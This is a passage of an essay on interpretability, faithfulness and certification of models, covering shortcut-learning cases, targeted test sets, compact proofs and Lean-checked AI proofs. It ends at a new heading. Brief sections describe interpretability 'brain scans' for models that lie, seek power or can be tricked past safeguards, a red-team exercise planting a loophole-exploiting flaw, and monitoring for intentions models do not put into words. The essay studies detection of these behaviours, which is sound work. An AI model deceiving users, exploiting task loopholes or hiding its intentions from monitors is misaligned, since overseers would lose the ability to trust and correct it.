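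Inspecting the mechanism could also show that a model does not use a shortcut it was suspected of using. On popular datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, models can do well after reading only one of the two sentences. This is a shortcut because the task is defined by the relation between them. But according to Lee and colleagues, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily use this shortcut.

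Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common types of method yet meets all three conditions. The sparse autoencoders in the table are networks that break activations down into features. Concept bottleneck models have to predict concepts chosen by experts and then base their answers on those concepts. Attention maps show which words or image patches a model's attention heads draw on.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
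|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

One difficulty with sparse autoencoders is that a feature's meaning can depend on the data. For example, researchers found a refusal feature in chat conversations that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

A method that met all three conditions could show that the neuron responds to doctors. Calling this a fault requires a further premise, for example that a person's job should not determine their gender in a translation. In Lee and colleagues' examples, the premise comes from a concern about bias, a legal ban on using certain characteristics, or the definition of the task.

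*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes formal certificates for explanations. It includes a theorem in which a reliable model and a compromised one get the same results on every check of their predictions, including accuracy and calibration, but different results on a check of their explanations. The explanation check measures faithfulness and *stability*, which is how little the explanation changes when the input or the conditions change slightly. The two models also differ in accuracy after deployment.

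This is a good argument against certifying a model by its predictions alone. But neither measure depends on which features the model ought to use. According to the paper, faithfulness can be exact for models that add up separate contributions, because the contributions provably sum to the output. The pneumonia model is of this kind, so it could score perfectly on faithfulness with the asthma rule still in it.

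### A "brain scan" for models

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding many problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick it past its safeguards. He argued that behaviour is poor evidence of deception, and compared relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

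Amodei also described an exercise in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several "blue teams" then tried to find the flaw. More than one succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools effectively.

Amodei has kept to this view since. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that looking inside a model could reveal worrying signs even when its behaviour seems fine. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on careful training, the ability to see what the model is doing, and a willingness to hold it back.

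If a scan found that a model tends to deceive its users, most people would call that a fault, with little need for a separate argument about standards. For many other mechanisms, whether they count as faults depends on what someone wants the model to do.

### The same model with a different task

If a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, the explanation "it adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*" is completely faithful. The program's method is valid for counting the balls in a triangle with *n* rows but invalid for computing factorials. The program and the explanation are the same in both cases, so any score that depends only on how well they match is also the same.

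The argument can be put in symbols. Let φ(*g*, *h*) be a faithfulness score for explanation *g* of model *h*, and let V(*h*, *s*) be 1 if the model is valid by standard *s* and 0 if it isn't. If the score determined validity, there would be a rule *r* such that

V(*h*, *s*) = *r*(φ(*g*, *h*))

for every standard *s*. When the standard changes from triangles to factorials, the left side changes from 1 to 0. The right side doesn't contain *s*, so it cannot change. No such rule exists, however good the score is.

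This argument applies only to the score, not to the content of the explanation, so a reader who knows the subject can still reject the program. One could also reply that this program gives wrong answers about factorials, and that a faithful explanation may be enough when the model's outputs are right.

### Markers on chest X-rays

Oh and Jin examine this reply for models that scientists use to learn about the world. They consider three cases in which a model agrees with the phenomenon over an increasingly wide range.

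In a 2021 study, DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays kept back for testing. The areas that heatmaps highlighted included the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the *laterality markers*, letters that show which side of the body is which. The researchers confirmed that the markers mattered by swapping them between positive and negative X-rays, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

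The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so signs of the source also predicted the diagnosis. At new hospitals this correlation disappeared, and the networks lost about half their performance.

Oh and Jin stress that the heatmaps were faithful throughout. The heatmaps highlighted the markers in the same way as they highlighted cloudy areas of the lung, which can be a sign of disease. People could tell which was spurious only if they knew where the images came from and what radiologists examine.

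### The patient who never arrives

The problem appeared at new hospitals because the link between marker and diagnosis broke down there. Oh and Jin next suppose that a misleading feature is correlated with the disease in every population that anyone can test. They suggest positioning, which is how staff arrange a patient for the X-ray. Oh and Jin set aside the part of positioning that follows from the angle of the X-ray. The rest had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets.

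Suppose one model classifies patients by signs of disease and another by how they are positioned. If sick patients are always positioned differently from healthy ones, the two models give identical answers and score the same on every measure of accuracy. Testing them on another population would distinguish them only if some patients there had one feature without the other, and by assumption none do. The models would give different answers for a hypothetical patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy person.

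| Patient | Model that reads disease | Model that reads positioning |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, in the usual position for sick patients | Sick | Sick |
| Healthy, in the usual position for healthy patients | Healthy | Healthy |
| Sick, in the usual position for healthy patients | Sick | Healthy |

(A healthy patient in the position usual for sick ones would separate the models just as well.)

Since such a patient never turns up by chance, researchers have to produce the case on purpose. They could edit an X-ray to add signs of disease without changing the positioning, but they would need to know what the disease looks like in any position. Or they could look for a ward that positions all its patients the same way, but they would need to know, from something other than the model, that the ward's rule breaks the link between positioning and disease. They could not learn either of these things by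 collecting more ordinary X-rays.

This case supports Lee and colleagues in one respect. The two models make the same predictions, but their faithful explanations would differ, because one relies on the lungs and the other on posture. Interpretability could therefore reveal something that no amount of ordinary validation would. However, checking that the explanations are faithful normally means changing one feature without the other, which again takes an edited image or something like it. If the check succeeds, the researchers know only that a model relies on posture, and they still need medical knowledge to say that posture is not a sign of the disease.

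### Two routes to the same answers

Oh and Jin's last case has no misleading feature. Two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one of them works in the same way as the phenomenon.

For example, suppose a builder makes a square patio by laying one tile, then an L-shaped border of three tiles around two of its sides, then a border of five, and so on. One model computes the number of tiles after *n* stages by adding the first *n* odd numbers. Another multiplies *n* by *n*. They always agree, because the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². After four stages, both give 16.

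Suppose a scientist who never saw the patio being built has one of these models and a faithful explanation of it. She may correctly conclude from the adding model that the patio grew border by border, or wrongly conclude from the multiplying model that the builder laid complete rows. Either way, her model is perfectly reliable and her explanation is perfectly faithful, so she is just lucky if she has the model that leads her to the truth. Oh and Jin argue that reliability and faithfulness cannot justify her belief even when it is true, since they would have supported a false belief equally well.

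The difference matters if someone asks what would happen if the circumstances changed. If the builder leaves out the border of three tiles, the total after four stages is 13. Deleting the matching step from the adding model also gives 13, but the multiplying model has no step for the border.

For someone who only wants to order tiles, the multiplying model is a sound method, backed by a proof, and is also quicker. It fails only by a stricter standard that requires the model to reproduce how the patio grew. Oh and Jin's conclusion is about claims of this stricter kind, so their last case does not uncover a hidden shortcut. The positioning model has a more serious problem, because it would misdiagnose a patient who could exist. A doctor has reason to reject it whether or not its steps resemble anything in the body.

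Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how a phenomenon might work. But scientists should take the suggestion seriously only if it has some outside support, for example from existing theory, similar systems they already understand or a possible experiment. Otherwise, the feature in the explanation may be an accident of the training data.

### Prediction, causal constraints and expert readers

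Some philosophers, known as reliabilists, hold that a good record of predictions can justify relying on a model even if nobody knows how it works. Oh and Jin accept this for prediction. A weather service can use a model that forecasts rain well, whether or not its internal steps resemble what happens in the atmosphere. But the record covers only the conditions in which the predictions were made. The positioning model would stay accurate until a hospital changed how it positions patients, and the hospital could not predict the failure from the record.

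Another reply is to build knowledge of causes into the model. Developers could force an X-ray model to estimate the cloudiness of the lungs first, and to base its diagnosis on that estimate alone. A faithful explanation would then describe a step that doctors recognise. Oh and Jin grant that such a constraint can stop a model from relying on positioning instead of signs of disease, but argue that the developers supplied the causal claim themselves by choosing the design, so the explanation only repeats that claim.

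The constraint also lets the model estimate cloudiness by any method that fits the data, so the difference between the two patio models can recur within that step. If developers train the estimate on X-rays in which cloudy lungs and positioning always go together, the part of the model labelled "cloudiness" may learn to detect positioning instead. The constraint protects against a misleading feature only if each part measures the property it is named after.

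The reply with the most practical support is that a faithful explanation and a reader who knows the subject can together show that a model is wrong, which neither could do alone. A radiologist who sees a heatmap highlight a marker knows that something is wrong, and the doctors in the pneumonia project knew that their model was wrong about asthma. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Koh and colleagues (2020) in which a concept bottleneck model of knee arthritis did significantly better after experts edited its predictions.

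But readers can overlook faults. In the study of dog-breed classifiers, people who had not been told about possible shortcuts did not reject the faulty models. An expert may also object to a method that is unfamiliar but correct, such as Claude's way of adding two numbers. In scientific research, people often use a model to learn something no expert knows yet, so there may be nobody who can tell whether the highlighted feature is a discovery or an accident.

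As Oh and Jin point out, agreement with expert annotations supports an explanation only if we assume that the model already tracks the phenomenon. This limits the suggestion in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that developers could use such agreement to certify explanations where heatmaps are unstable. Scoring heatmaps by their overlap with a hand-drawn box has the same weakness.

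### One bad dependence is enough to refute

Given a standard, it is much easier to show that a mechanism is invalid than to show that it is valid. Let D(*x*) be the set of things that the model's output depends on for input *x*, and let A(*x*) be the set that the standard allows. Validity requires at least that

D(*x*) ⊆ A(*x*) for every relevant input *x*

To refute this, researchers need only one input *x* for which D(*x*) contains an item that isn't in A(*x*). They can find one by swapping the laterality marker on a few X-rays. The refutation holds regardless of how the rest of the network works or how many X-rays it reads correctly.

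A refutation still takes care. An edited image may change the output because the editing left a visible seam, so DeGrave and colleagues also swapped random patches to check for this. The standard has to rule out the model's particular use of a feature, since a network may have a legitimate use even for a watermark. The result may also apply to only some of the model's answers, as it did for the horse classifier.

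To certify the model, researchers would need a complete list of what matters for every relevant input, and they would have to show that the model combines these things properly. This can be realistic for a model as simple as the pneumonia model, and a proof can sometimes cover every input at once if a formal specification exists. Large language models are much harder to certify this way. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the total.

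Sampling inputs gives weaker assurance. Suppose researchers had a perfect method for listing what an output depends on, applied it to 1,000 randomly chosen X-rays and found nothing wrong. If 0.3% of all X-rays involved a bad dependence, the chance of missing every one would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 0.3%. A hospital group that takes 100,000 X-rays a year might still have up to 300 affected patients, and the figure would not apply to a hospital whose X-rays were never in the sample.

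Two laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly pursued a full understanding of how networks work, but now concentrates on monitoring models for bad intentions they do not put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which may make chains of thought less useful for catching faults.

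Work of this kind looks for particular things a model shouldn't depend on, so it doesn't need a complete account of the model. A search that finds nothing can be informative if people know how often it detects real flaws. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a serious hidden flaw, and that a scan finds 90% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. It catches 18 of the flawed models and passes 82 models, of which two are flawed. A clean scan would lower the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 2.4%. If the scan finds only 30% of flaws, 94 models pass and 14 of them are flawed, so the chance of a flaw after a clean scan is still about 15%.

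Exercises like the one with red and blue teams let researchers estimate the detection rate, because someone knows what is wrong with the model. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, for which nobody has a list to check the scan against.

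## Checks that bring their own standard

For some tasks, people can write down in advance the standard that a faithful explanation of a model does not supply. Benefit rules can state exactly who qualifies, and logic determines exactly what counts as a proof. Researchers can then check a model, or its output, against that standard.

### One rule at a time

In 1993, Bench-Capon tested neural networks on an invented welfare benefit that pays for visits to a husband or wife in hospital. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, describe that experiment and repeat it with modern software. A person qualifies by meeting all six conditions:

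1. They have reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. They have paid at least four of their last five contributions.
3. They are married to the patient.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

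Each case consisted of 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant numbers. Bench-Capon trained three networks on 2,400 cases, and they classified between 98.75% and 99.25% of new cases correctly, but they had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance. When a person met all the other conditions, the networks classified that person as eligible at any distance.

They could score so well because of how the cases were made. Half the people in them were eligible. To make an ineligible person, a program broke one condition on purpose and filled in the unrelated facts at random, so that on average 4.1 of the six conditions failed. A network that ignores age and distance goes wrong only on an ineligible person who happens to meet the other four conditions. With the ranges of values that Steging and colleagues used, random facts meet all four with probability

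6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/10 ≈ 0.014

The factors stand for contributions, marriage, absence and capital. Of the 32 ways to pay or miss five contributions, six include at least four payments. Nearly everyone who was too young or lived at the wrong distance therefore also failed a condition that the network had learned. In the 1993 data, four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of cases correctly.

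Steging and colleagues built test sets that target one condition at a time. In the distance set, everyone meets the other five conditions, so only the distance and the type of patient decide the answer. Half of them are eligible, and a network that ignores distance gets 50%. In a similar set for age, 42.5% are eligible. Following Bench-Capon, they also changed the training data so that each ineligible person failed exactly one condition. Their three network designs gave similar results, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers for one of them.

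| Training cases | New cases, original kind | New cases, one failure each | Age set | Distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, original kind | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000, original kind | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000, one failure each | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The two networks trained on 50,000 cases looked equally good on new cases of the original kind, although only one had learned the conditions on age and distance. On single-failure cases, the other scored close to the 83.3% that a network would get if it ignored age and distance but had learned the remaining four conditions perfectly.

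Changing the training data helped in 1993 too, but not enough. The retrained networks scored about 98% on single-failure cases, yet they treated women as pensioners from about 45 and men from about 50. A threshold 15 years too low affects only about one such case in 50, if ages are evenly spread. Bench-Capon found the error by looking at how the output changed with age. In the later study, the networks trained on 50,000 single-failure cases changed their output at the right ages.

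Steging and colleagues also used real law, the Dutch rules on when people must pay for damage they have caused. They reduced these rules to ten yes-or-no facts, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different cases. Networks trained on about a third of the cases scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test. However, the law also requires that the act can be imputed to the person, and when only this condition failed, the networks usually said the person had to pay anyway. Steging and colleagues put the error rate in such cases at 87.5%. The networks' accuracy of 91% to 94% on the whole targeted set implies a lower rate, roughly 50% to 70%, but either figure is far higher than the 1% to 2% error rate on the ordinary test.

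A good score on a targeted set shows that a network's answers follow one rule when all the other conditions are met. The network may still answer incorrectly when several conditions fail together, and the score does not show how it reaches its answers. Someone also has to know the rule to write the cases.

### Proofs that use an account of the mechanism

A proof can cover every possible input, even when there are too many to test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved guarantees about models that pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 of these models, each with a single attention head, no MLP layers and only 8,320 weights. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of all possible sequences.

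The researchers first found that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to into the answer. Given 10, 30, 50, 20, it attends almost entirely to the 50 and answers 50.

They then wrote programs that calculate a guarantee from a model's weights. For each program C, they proved that

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

for every model M of this design. The proof for a particular model consists of that general argument and a record of the program's calculations, so a program that does less work gives a shorter proof. The table shows four of the 102 strategies they tried.

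| Strategy | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9 |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3 |
| Check pairs of numbers, and bound the rest | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2 |
| The same, with cruder bounds | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9 |

Running the model on every sequence gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding of the model, but takes far too long for larger tasks. Understanding the model shortens the proof by showing which sequences can safely be skipped. The answer is based on a weighted mixture of what the head would copy from each position, so Gross and colleagues could prove that the model must get 10, 30, 50, 20 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. These sequences keep the largest number and the last one, where the model gives its answer, and contain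 at most one other value, as in 10, 10, 50, 20 or 30, 30, 50, 20. There are 16.8 million possible sequences, but fewer than 64³ = 262,144 such combinations of three numbers.

The guarantee is weaker where the account is incomplete, because the researchers have to assume the worst about anything it leaves out. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two parts. For small numbers the parts are 10 and −8, and for large numbers they are 2 and 0, so the lead is always 2. If the account leaves out that both parts depend on the same number, the researchers have to add the worst value of each, 2 and −8. They get −6, so they can't guarantee that the model is right. Once they know how the parts are connected, they can prove it with hardly any extra work.

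In a real network, many small unexplained parts can add up in this way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several components separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account tended to give better guarantees.

A shortcut that failed on many sequences would lower the accuracy that the proof guarantees, even if it worked on every sequence in a test sample. However, the guarantee is about the model's accuracy, and the account of the mechanism is only a means of proving it. A similar argument gave the condition under which Claude's method for 36 + 59 must produce the right sum, though for an idealised version of the method.

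### From toy models towards language models

Later studies applied the approach to somewhat harder cases. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, used it on an MLP layer in models that add numbers modulo 59. In the clock-face network, Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but not how the layer turns one into the other. In the related models that Yip and colleagues studied, the neurons act like thin rectangles that together approximate the area under a curve:

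∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π, and w sets how often the numbers go around the circle. The right side is the same kind of cosine that the clock-face method relies on, and it is largest when c is the correct answer. Because the integral's exact value is known, the researchers could bound the layer's error without running every pair of inputs.

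In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used proofs to compare explanations of networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of how such networks do this. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues wrote a program that uses any given explanation to compute a valid lower bound on a network's accuracy, so a wrong explanation can produce a weak guarantee but never a false one. Using their own explanation, they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to try every input. They got no useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. This counts in favour of the new explanation, although a cleverer proof might have produced stronger guarantees from the earlier ones.

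Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for particular models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate them automatically from features that a second network finds across several layers. In experiments with small language models that write simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers but not for a whole model, because the errors were too large.

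Another option is to give up proof and calculate an estimate from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this by tracking the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat random sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Its advantage grew as events became rarer, which matters because random samples tend to miss rare failures. However, the networks tested were untrained and had random weights.

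Some researchers have reached real language models by proving something different, namely that an explanation matches the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the simplified networks that researchers often use in place of a model's own layers. For a layer L and its stand-in T, they look for a number δ such that

|L(h) − T(h)| ≤ δ

for every activation h in a range that covers rewordings of a sentence. The bars stand for the largest difference in any single component. In one layer of GPT-2, retraining the stand-in with such proofs in mind lowered the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of its 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest when the wording changed. GPT-2 may be partly responsible, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its own prediction in 21% of cases.

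The method works on one layer at a time, and a small δ certifies only that the stand-in is faithful. δ could be just as small for a layer that carries out a shortcut. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the same limitation. It finds circuits that provably agree with image classifiers over a continuous range of inputs, so a circuit that provably agreed with the horse classifier would also have to respond to the source tag.

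### Certifying a proof without explaining how the model found it

Sometimes people can check what a model produces without knowing anything about the model. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, a widely used system for checking proofs, the theorem and its proof are written as code, and a program called the kernel checks every step.

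In November 2026, mathematicians used Lean to confirm a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

for s greater than 1 and extends to all complex numbers except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has real part ½, which has important consequences for the distribution of prime numbers.

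Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, after months of guiding Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no readable version because the written ones ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists four things that they had established:

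1. The formal statement in Mathlib correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
3. The theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

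The fourth check also guarded against faults in the checkers. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is sound. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean takes a statement and a proof, and either accepts or rejects the proof. If Lean accepts it, the statement follows from the axioms, whether Claude found the steps through insight, trial and error or a lucky guess. Lean would have rejected the leap from one failed case to all n ≥ 2 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Putnam solution. Running a model's reasoning as a program does not guarantee that the conclusion follows.

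A certificate does not explain why a theorem is true. Rubinstein has used AI models to help write a 265-page guide to the proof. As of late November, the guide reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but did not fully prove any of them. The certificate also applies only to this proof. If Claude writes another proof, somebody has to run the checks again, although that is much easier than finding out how Claude works.

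### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel does not check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His Lean version looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

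People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended theorem is more likely to mislead. For example, a version of Fermat's theorem that covered only n = 4 would be correct and fairly easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

Something like this has happened on a large scale, though without any deception. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290 cases that the Xena post counts, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw a paper alongside a valid Lean proof could easily assume that it did.

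Checking the statement can be a big job. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the formal statement, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

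The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much safer because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a formal version for Mathlib the year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose what the proof had to establish. Researchers who use Lean to study AI models also need this kind of check. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) proves theorems about what attention heads can compute, and a Lean expert compares each formal statement with the claim in words.

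Tests and guarantees for neural networks can go wrong in the same way. Steging and colleagues describe the capital limit in words as no more than £3,000, but their formula requires less than £3,000. Someone with exactly £3,000 qualifies under the description but not the formula. A network that followed the description would be marked wrong on that case, and the test could not show which version the benefit's designers intended.

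The guarantee for the models that find the largest number assumes that every sequence is equally likely. The step that copies a number into the answer is unreliable for numbers below about 7. This hardly affects the guarantee, because all four numbers are that small in only about one in 7,000 sequences. But someone who used such a model to find the oldest of four children in a nursery would give it almost only small numbers. The proof would still be correct, but it would be of little use to them. Gross and colleagues say that their method extends easily to other distributions, but the user has to specify which one applies.

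### When nobody can write the standard down

Law is less exact than the welfare example suggests. Bench-Capon's experiment was part of an inquiry into *open texture*, the problem that rules use terms whose application nobody has settled in advance. One of the ten facts in the Dutch cases is whether an act broke an unwritten rule of proper conduct. A judge may have to think hard about that, but the network receives only a yes or no. The targeted tests check how the network combines such answers, not whether the answers are right.

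Medical diagnosis has even less of an exact standard. No radiologist can write down which patterns of pixels amount to pneumonia. If someone could, an ordinary program could apply the rule, and there would be little reason to train a network. A few lines of code could likewise calculate the welfare benefit or find the largest of four numbers. Mathematics is an exception because a proof can be extremely hard to find even when a computer can check it.

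Doctors can still write down parts of a standard. They know that swapping the letter marker on an X-ray should not change the diagnosis, and that having asthma should not make a patient look safer to send home. Targeted cases can test these rules one at a time. But no list of such rules fully defines who is ill, the way the six welfare conditions define who is eligible. A network could follow every rule on the list and still rely on something nobody thought to include, such as how staff position the patient.

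*Computation, not weight access* (2026) studied a related task, in which language models audit small networks that make clinical predictions. When OpenAI's Astra had a calculation tool, it did as well with the networks' predictions alone as with access to their weights. The results also match earlier work in which language models could find planted problems but had more trouble declaring a network healthy. This fits the asymmetry between refuting a model and certifying it.

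Proving that a diagnostic model is accurate would require a formal description of the patients it will be used on and of what counts as an error. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, whose estimates have a similar requirement, suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as suitable settings. Most existing proofs about neural networks show something narrower, such as that small changes to an image will not change the output. A classifier that relied on the letter marker might well pass such a test, because small changes would leave the marker readable.

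No one can check a diagnosis the way Lean checks a proof. A biopsy or the course of the illness may later show that the model was right about one patient, but this doesn't confirm the steps that led to the answer. Sometimes the outcome doesn't even answer the question that matters. In the pneumonia project, for example, the hospital records could not show how many asthmatic patients would have survived at home.

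## Decisions about people: an accurate reason can be a bad reason

Suppose a lender's model refuses a woman a loan, and the lender tells her truthfully that the main reason was her postcode. An intervention confirms this, since the model approves the loan when only her postcode is changed. She can still ask whether her address is a fair reason to refuse her. That question is about a norm, so the lender can't answer it just by showing that people in her area repay less often.

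### Explaining a decision and justifying it

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things the woman might want from the lender. An *explanation* describes the process that led to a decision, and succeeds if she understands it. A *justification* gives reasons meant to make the decision acceptable, and succeeds if she finds the decision legitimate.

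In their loan example, the lender explains a refusal by saying that the applicant's income is too low to cover the instalments safely. The applicant may wonder who decided what counts as too low. To justify the refusal, the lender adds that its policy protects people from debts they can't bear, that it based the threshold on statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that applicants who fall just short can get a different product or a new assessment.

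Tajouri and colleagues divide both explanations and justifications into four types, based mainly on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work. They apply these types to university admissions in France, where the Parcoursup platform has handled applications for first-year courses since 2018. About 23,000 applicants a year appeal to the regional education authorities. Others write to the universities, and a single department may get 500 to 1,000 requests, which it often answers with standard letters.

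| Type | An explanation reports | A justification argues that | In French admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | how the algorithm works | it meets scientific and technical standards | The help service described the algorithm, but applicants wanted advice on where to apply |
| Norm-oriented | which norms the designers built in | the system complies with a norm, whether or not the designers had it in mind | Officials said the system was legal, but applicants thought good students deserved their chosen course |
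| Expressive | the designers' motives and values | the decision fits values that the recipient shares | Officials valued efficient matching, but applicants found the process dehumanising |
| Communicative | whatever the recipient needs to know, through dialogue | the decision is legitimate, through an exchange of arguments | There was hardly any dialogue |

Master's courses had a more serious problem. Tajouri and colleagues cite a book on admissions appeals in which the director of a law programme says selection is based on grades in practice, although regulations forbid this. In the official record, a rejected candidate's level is "satisfactory", while successful candidates are "excellent". A faithful explanation would have shown that the university used a criterion it was not allowed to use.

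Tajouri and colleagues consider dialogue the most promising remedy, but they did not test whether it would persuade rejected applicants. Under their definition, a justification succeeds if the recipient accepts it, so a merely plausible one can succeed. They recognise this weakness, and imagine a company that automatically rejects job applicants from outside a wealthy neighbourhood. The company says it hires locally to support the community, but this may hide a wish to exclude poorer or ethnic minority candidates.

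### Does the stated reason have to be the real one?

Some philosophers argue that people affected by a decision need to know why it is correct, and that how the model reached it doesn't matter. Models often rely on proxies for the things that make a decision right. For example, a model might recommend palliative care over chemotherapy partly because of a patient's ethnicity. The recommendation might be right because chemotherapy would spoil his enjoyment of food, which matters a great deal to him and his community. If his doctor had overlooked this, telling her that the model used his ethnicity would not help her see it. A second program might help her see it by writing an argument from medical knowledge and the patient's values, even if the first model had used neither.

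On this view, a challenge to a decision should succeed if and only if the decision fails the relevant standard, whatever happened inside the model. Fairness is harder to judge, because each reason may sound acceptable even when the pattern of decisions is not. Suppose a lender refuses people with credit scores below 720 in one district and below 660 in another. An applicant from the first district with a score of 680 hears only that she needed 720, which sounds reasonable. Defenders of justification reply that auditors could compare the stated reasons across many applicants and notice the two thresholds. We judge human officials in much the same way, by checking whether they give good reasons and apply them consistently, since we can't read their minds.

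Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, hold that justification requires explanation. An institution can't properly defend a decision procedure without saying what the procedure is. But they agree that a technical account of a model is not enough to justify its use. They think institutions should also have to defend their aims and design choices to regulators with the power to act, not just to individual applicants.

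Suppose the applicant with a score of 680 also has an income low enough to justify a refusal, and the lender cites her income instead of her score. Refusing her may be the right outcome. But if the model did not use income, it will approve someone in the other district with the same income and the same score. Her income would have been a proper basis for refusing her, but it doesn't show that the lender made the decision properly.

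The strength of this objection depends on who makes the decision. If the doctor reads the argument about food, checks it with the patient and agrees, it becomes her reason for recommending palliative care, and the model only prompted her to consider it. If a lender sends out thousands of automatic refusals, nobody checks the stated reasons and adopts them, and those reasons may have had nothing to do with any of the decisions.

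### Respectable reasons for either decision

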